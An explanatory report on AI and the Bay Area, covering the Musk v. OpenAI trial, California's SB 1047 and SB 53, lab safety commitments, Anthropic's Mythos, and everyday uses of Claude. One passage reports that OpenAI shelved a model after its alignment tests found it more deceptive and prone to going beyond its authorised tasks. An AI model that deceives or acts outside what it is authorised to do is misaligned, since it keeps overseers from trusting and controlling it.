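Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching their duty to its nonprofit mission by building a for-profit company, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The trial opened in federal court in Oakland on 28 April 2026. Musk testified that day, Myrow (2026) reported for NPR in *Musk and Altman to face off over the future of OpenAI*.

KQED's *Lawyers for Elon Musk and Sam Altman Make Their Final Case* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, relied on OpenAI's first mission statement, which promised freedom from the need to generate financial return, and on early messages in which both Musk and Altman supported a nonprofit devoted to safety.

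OpenAI replied that Musk had known the nonprofit would need to change, had taken part in the discussions and had proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. KQED (2026) reported from the cross-examination on an email that gave OpenAI's lawyers some support. In it, Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, another of his companies, that he worried Google was moving faster and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". Altman testified on 12 May that OpenAI had needed capital and that Musk had tried to take control before leaving in 2018, according to KQED's *Sam Altman Defends Himself From Elon Musk Accusations in OpenAI Trial* (2026). Musk's lawyer questioned whether Altman was trustworthy, much as the board had in 2023.

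The defence also attacked Musk's motives. Russell Cohen, a lawyer for Microsoft, got him to agree that he had sued Microsoft only in November 2024, after founding xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. The exchange appears in KQED's *Are Elon Musk and OpenAI Fighting an AI Arms Race?* (2026). The timing suggests that Musk had something to gain, but he could be self-interested and still be right about a broken promise. His email is more damaging because it shows that he had doubted the nonprofit form himself, which weakens his claim that everyone understood it to be permanent.

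The court ruled against Musk after a three-week trial, and the October 2025 structure stayed in place. Myrow discussed the outcome in *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics*, an episode of another KQED podcast. Musk's defeat is weak evidence that the foundation has real control, since the case centred on promises among the founders and the overlap between the boards is a separate problem. By 21 May, when Mike Isaac of *The New York Times* analysed the case in KQED's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026), discussion had turned to OpenAI selling shares to the public. Unless the terms change, people who buy those shares will have no say in choosing its directors.

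## Safety promises, regulation and the labs' effect on the Bay Area

OpenAI's foundation can stop a model's release, but only if its directors choose to. In August 2024 California's legislature tried to put some of the labs' safety decisions into law, and Madrigal discussed the bill for an hour from 9 a.m. on Thursday 29 August. KQED's *California Legislature Passes Controversial AI Bill* lists three guests, all reporters: Rachael Myrow from the station's newsroom, Cecilia Kang of *The New York Times* and Shirin Ghaffary of Bloomberg.

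The title was slightly premature. The State Assembly passed the bill, SB 1047, late on Wednesday afternoon, but according to CalMatters (2024) the Senate did not approve the amended version until Thursday morning. The panel may have gone on air before that final vote. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 to 1 in May, so there was little doubt that it would approve the amended one.

KQED published no transcript of the hour, so the only way to tell whether any of the three took a side is to listen to the recording. Ghaffary also discussed the bill on the Bloomberg programme *California's Controversial AI Bill Could Upend the Industry*, where she explained why the questions it raised could remain after a veto.

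Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco congresswoman and former House speaker, criticised the bill again on air that morning, KQED reported. KQED lists her interview, about her book *The Art of Power*, as a separate episode. Her remarks aired in the second hour, Kim's usual slot, though a reader of the news story could easily attribute them to Madrigal's programme.

### What SB 1047 would have required

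The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (Alvarado, 2024, *A Look at California's Sweeping AI Safety Bill*). It applied to companies that spent at least $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one. They would have had to test whether the model could help someone cause a disaster, such as a cyberattack on a power plant.

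Developers would also have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), the attorney general could have held them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. According to KQED's summary, the bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required a "kill switch", a way for the developer to shut the model down.

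The same summary lists misinformation among the dangers the bill addressed, which is misleading. The bill defined critical harm as mass-casualty weapons, very costly cyberattacks and comparable disasters. It would not have covered a chatbot that spread false stories about an election.

Suppose a lab spends $150 million training a model. It must test the model, write a safety plan and keep a way to shut it down. A second company that spends $12 million adapting the model takes on duties of its own. A student who adapts it for $600, roughly what the Stanford researchers spent on Alpaca in 2023, has no such duties, but the original lab must have taken reasonable care over what cheap adapted versions might do. Companies such as Meta, which let anyone download their models, particularly disliked the rule about adapted versions because they can't recall downloaded copies.

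### The labs' positions

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. He mainly argued that it would require the large labs to do what they had already promised. In July 2023, several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 that rules on the most serious AI risks should come from the federal government, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. On the same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that after recent amendments the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Anthropic had asked for many of those amendments, which dropped a proposed state regulator and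 limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred.

Some public figures took unexpected positions on the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although he owned an AI company that it might have covered. Three Democratic members of Congress from the Bay Area (Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna) tried to block it. London Breed, then San Francisco's mayor and a longtime ally of Wiener's, wrote that the bill needed more work with industry and community groups.

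OpenAI's preference for federal law is reasonable in principle, since a dangerous model can cause harm across state lines. But it assumes that Congress will act, and in the meantime it amounted to a preference for no law. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?*, from October 2026, links to an earlier KQED story with a headline about experts still urging federal lawmakers to regulate AI.

### The veto and the narrower law

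Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using the model in a risky setting. He thought a law aimed only at the biggest models could give the public a false sense of security.

He had a point, because training cost is a crude measure of danger and techniques get cheaper. But it is an odd reason to end up with less regulation, because if small models can be dangerous too, the natural remedy is a law that covers more of them.

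Ghaffary was right that the questions would remain. Myrow, her fellow panellist, later reported that a California lawmaker was ready to revive the fight, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. It does not require a kill switch. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company like OpenAI.

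Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, without the doubts it had expressed about SB 1047. The bill required little change from Anthropic, which already published the kind of plan the law requires. KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, makes its view of the compromise clear.

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to curb states' power to regulate AI. KQED reported in 2026 on the limits of California's AI law. That year, Governor Gavin Newsom rejected a tougher measure and instead ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans.

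### How the labs' promises held up in 2026

SB 53 leaves the decision to release a model with the company, so a lot still depends on what the labs do voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a major product planned for October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026).

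This is decent evidence against the view that a lab will release whatever it builds. But OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the tests itself, and the delay was short, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Neither California bill would clearly have required the decision. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to connect a deceptive model to a possible disaster.

Anthropic had held back its model Mythos that spring, saying it was too powerful for public release. Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. KQED's *Anthropic's New AI Mythos Is a Cybersecurity Game-Changer* (2026), an hour-long program which Kim hosted, reports that about 40 technology companies, including some of Anthropic's competitors, received a limited version to find and fix their own weaknesses.

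Within days, Anthropic confirmed to KQED that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos through an outside vendor. It had found no evidence that the activity reached its own systems. The reported access resembles Meta's loss of control over LLaMA in 2023, though on a much smaller scale. A company that withholds a model also depends on the security of every supplier with access to it.

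Anthropic also committed to outside scrutiny. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), it announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It compared the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

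The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat more independent than it is. A bank examiner works for the government and can't be removed by the bank, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them. SB 1047 would have made yearly independent audits mandatory from 2026. But six people with broad access and the freedom to publish may well learn more than an auditor working through a statutory checklist.

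Some people who have worked at the labs don't trust these measures. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that the industry understands the potential risks and is moving ahead anyway, according to PBS News' *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). By mid-September, nearly 1,400 AI workers had signed an open letter asking for government oversight, according to KQED's announcement of Kim's hour on the warnings, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves calling for a slowdown.

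In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported for NPR that critics worried a slowdown would benefit the companies proposing it, because a pause among the largest firms could consolidate their power just as others were trying to catch up. A pause would preserve the leaders' advantage if every company had to stop at its current level, but rivals would gain on them if only the leaders stopped. SB 1047's cost threshold would similarly have put its burden on the leaders.

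Madrigal's hour on Anthropic's share sale came two months later, on 19 November. KQED expected one of the largest stock market debuts in history and promised to consider what the week's news meant for the economy. That week, network outages stranded millions of travellers and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia resigned. KQED's summary doesn't mention Anthropic's safety commitments. Two days later, in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that critics thought going public would test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success.

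The Mythos decision illustrates the worry. In April Anthropic could forgo the revenue from a public release and explain its decision to a fairly small group of investors. If a listed company did the same, its share price would probably move that afternoon, which would affect the many employees who own shares.

### Chatbots as friends, and AGI

Between the SB 1047 hour and these events, *Forum* covered how people were using the products. KQED billed *What's Next in Artificial Intelligence?*, from May 2025, as a discussion ranging from "chatbots that promise to be your friend" to AGI. The guests were Nitasha Tiku of *The Washington Post*, Jeff Horwitz of *The Wall Street Journal* and Kylie Robison of *Wired*. The page names no host, so Madrigal's involvement is unconfirmed, and without a transcript it is impossible to say what each guest expected.

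Horwitz, at least, had an obvious reason to be there, having reported in the *Journal* the previous month that Meta's companion chatbots would engage in sexual role-play, even with users who said they were children. He described harm that was already happening, which SB 1047 would not have addressed because it focused on catastrophes.

Madrigal's hour returned to AGI on 6 October 2026, with Kevin Roose booked as the guest. In its summary, KQED called AGI both the "holy grail" of machine learning researchers and the source of their biggest fears, but did not include when Roose expects it.

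### Madrigal and Claude

Madrigal's own view of the labs' products is clearest in KQED's *AI is Changing Fast. How Are You Using It Now?* (2026), which includes a partial transcript of his 26 February programme. His guests were Tiku, Maxwell Zeff of *Wired* and Heather Kelly, who reports on technology in everyday life.

He began by telling listeners that he knew many of them were deeply sceptical of AI and sympathised with many of their concerns. He did not assume it would be a net good, but he thought many people had an outdated idea of what the tools could do. His rule of thumb was that AI was "bad to very bad at human things", such as making art, writing interesting prose or surprising people with an insight. He said it was now astounding at "computer things", such as summarising a huge dataset or writing a small program to connect two internet services.

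The part about insight looked doubtful by October, when OpenAI released the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. His remarks about art and prose are a matter of taste, and many people would still agree with them.

Zeff explained that an engineer using a coding agent types a request in plain English, for instance to add a menu to a website. The agent can read the site's code and use tools on the engineer's computer, so it finds where the menu belongs and writes it. The engineer then reviews the result. A job that once took an hour or two now takes a minute of typing. People at technology companies told Zeff that their work had changed dramatically in six months, and many saw December 2025 as the turning point. He said workers in journalism, finance, law and medicine weren't yet seeing the same shift.

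Madrigal said that in a big survey of Fortune 500 companies, most had found that AI did nothing for productivity, yet a few months later the AI companies were saying that they used Claude to build the next Claude. These claims could both be true, because software is unusually easy to hand over to AI, since an engineer can run the code and see whether it works, and the labs' staff know the tools better than anyone. The labs also sell the tools, which is a reason to discount their staff's enthusiasm a little.

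His own example was more modest. He and his wife run a membership programme, and he used to number each new member by hand in a spreadsheet. He asked Claude to write a program that checks for new members and fills in the sheet, and Claude explained how to set it up online. By then the couple had automated about half a dozen household processes this way.

Kelly was less sure that people keep the time they save. She said she thinks of another project to try, and suddenly it is 11 p.m. and she is scrolling through TikTok. The work also needs checking, since "you can't fully trust it". Tiku blamed companies for much of the drudgery, because they keep customers' information in "walled gardens" that don't connect to one another. She welcomed anything that helped the user rather than the corporation holding the data.

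In October 2026 the San Francisco retailer Williams-Sonoma provided a new example of her complaint when it barred customers from letting AI agents shop on its websites without its written permission. A federal appeals court had ruled in August that when an agent shops for someone, the user is the one visiting the site, but the court still let companies set rules in their terms of service. Lauren Willis, a law professor at Loyola Marymount, told KQED that the ban was probably legal for now. She wanted a law requiring shops to accept agents and agents to act in the customer's interest. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University expected such bans to collapse once ordinary web browsers include the same features as agents.

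The transcript stops at the first break, just as Madrigal invites listeners to call in. He had promised to come back to the risks, so the surviving part probably makes the hour look friendlier to AI than it was.

### Work in San Francisco

Madrigal thought a future timeline would label this period "San Francisco, 2020s", whether or not AI turned out to be a bubble. No *Forum* episode that he hosted on the city's AI economy has turned up. KQED lists the most likely title, "How AI is Changing San Francisco's Economy and Culture", under its news desk, and Kim hosted the August 2024 episode on the low-paid workers who label data for AI.

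Axios found the city's AI firms hiring aggressively while many other software and technology jobs were declining, as companies tried to manage with fewer people or turned to automation. AI can't account for all of that decline. According to a state report that KQED cited, California already had nearly 100,000 fewer private-sector technology jobs in mid-2024 than two years earlier, well before the coding agents Zeff described.

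*Question of the Bay* (2026), from KALW, another San Francisco public radio station, reported that as of August 2026 AI had not caused the mass layoffs some people had predicted, and that Altman had retreated from his own forecast of a jobs apocalypse. Kundhan Dasari, a healthcare consultant in his 20s who uses AI to draft emails and analyse data, told the station he expected AI to make everyone work faster and didn't think anyone would slow down, which is much what Kelly had told Madrigal.
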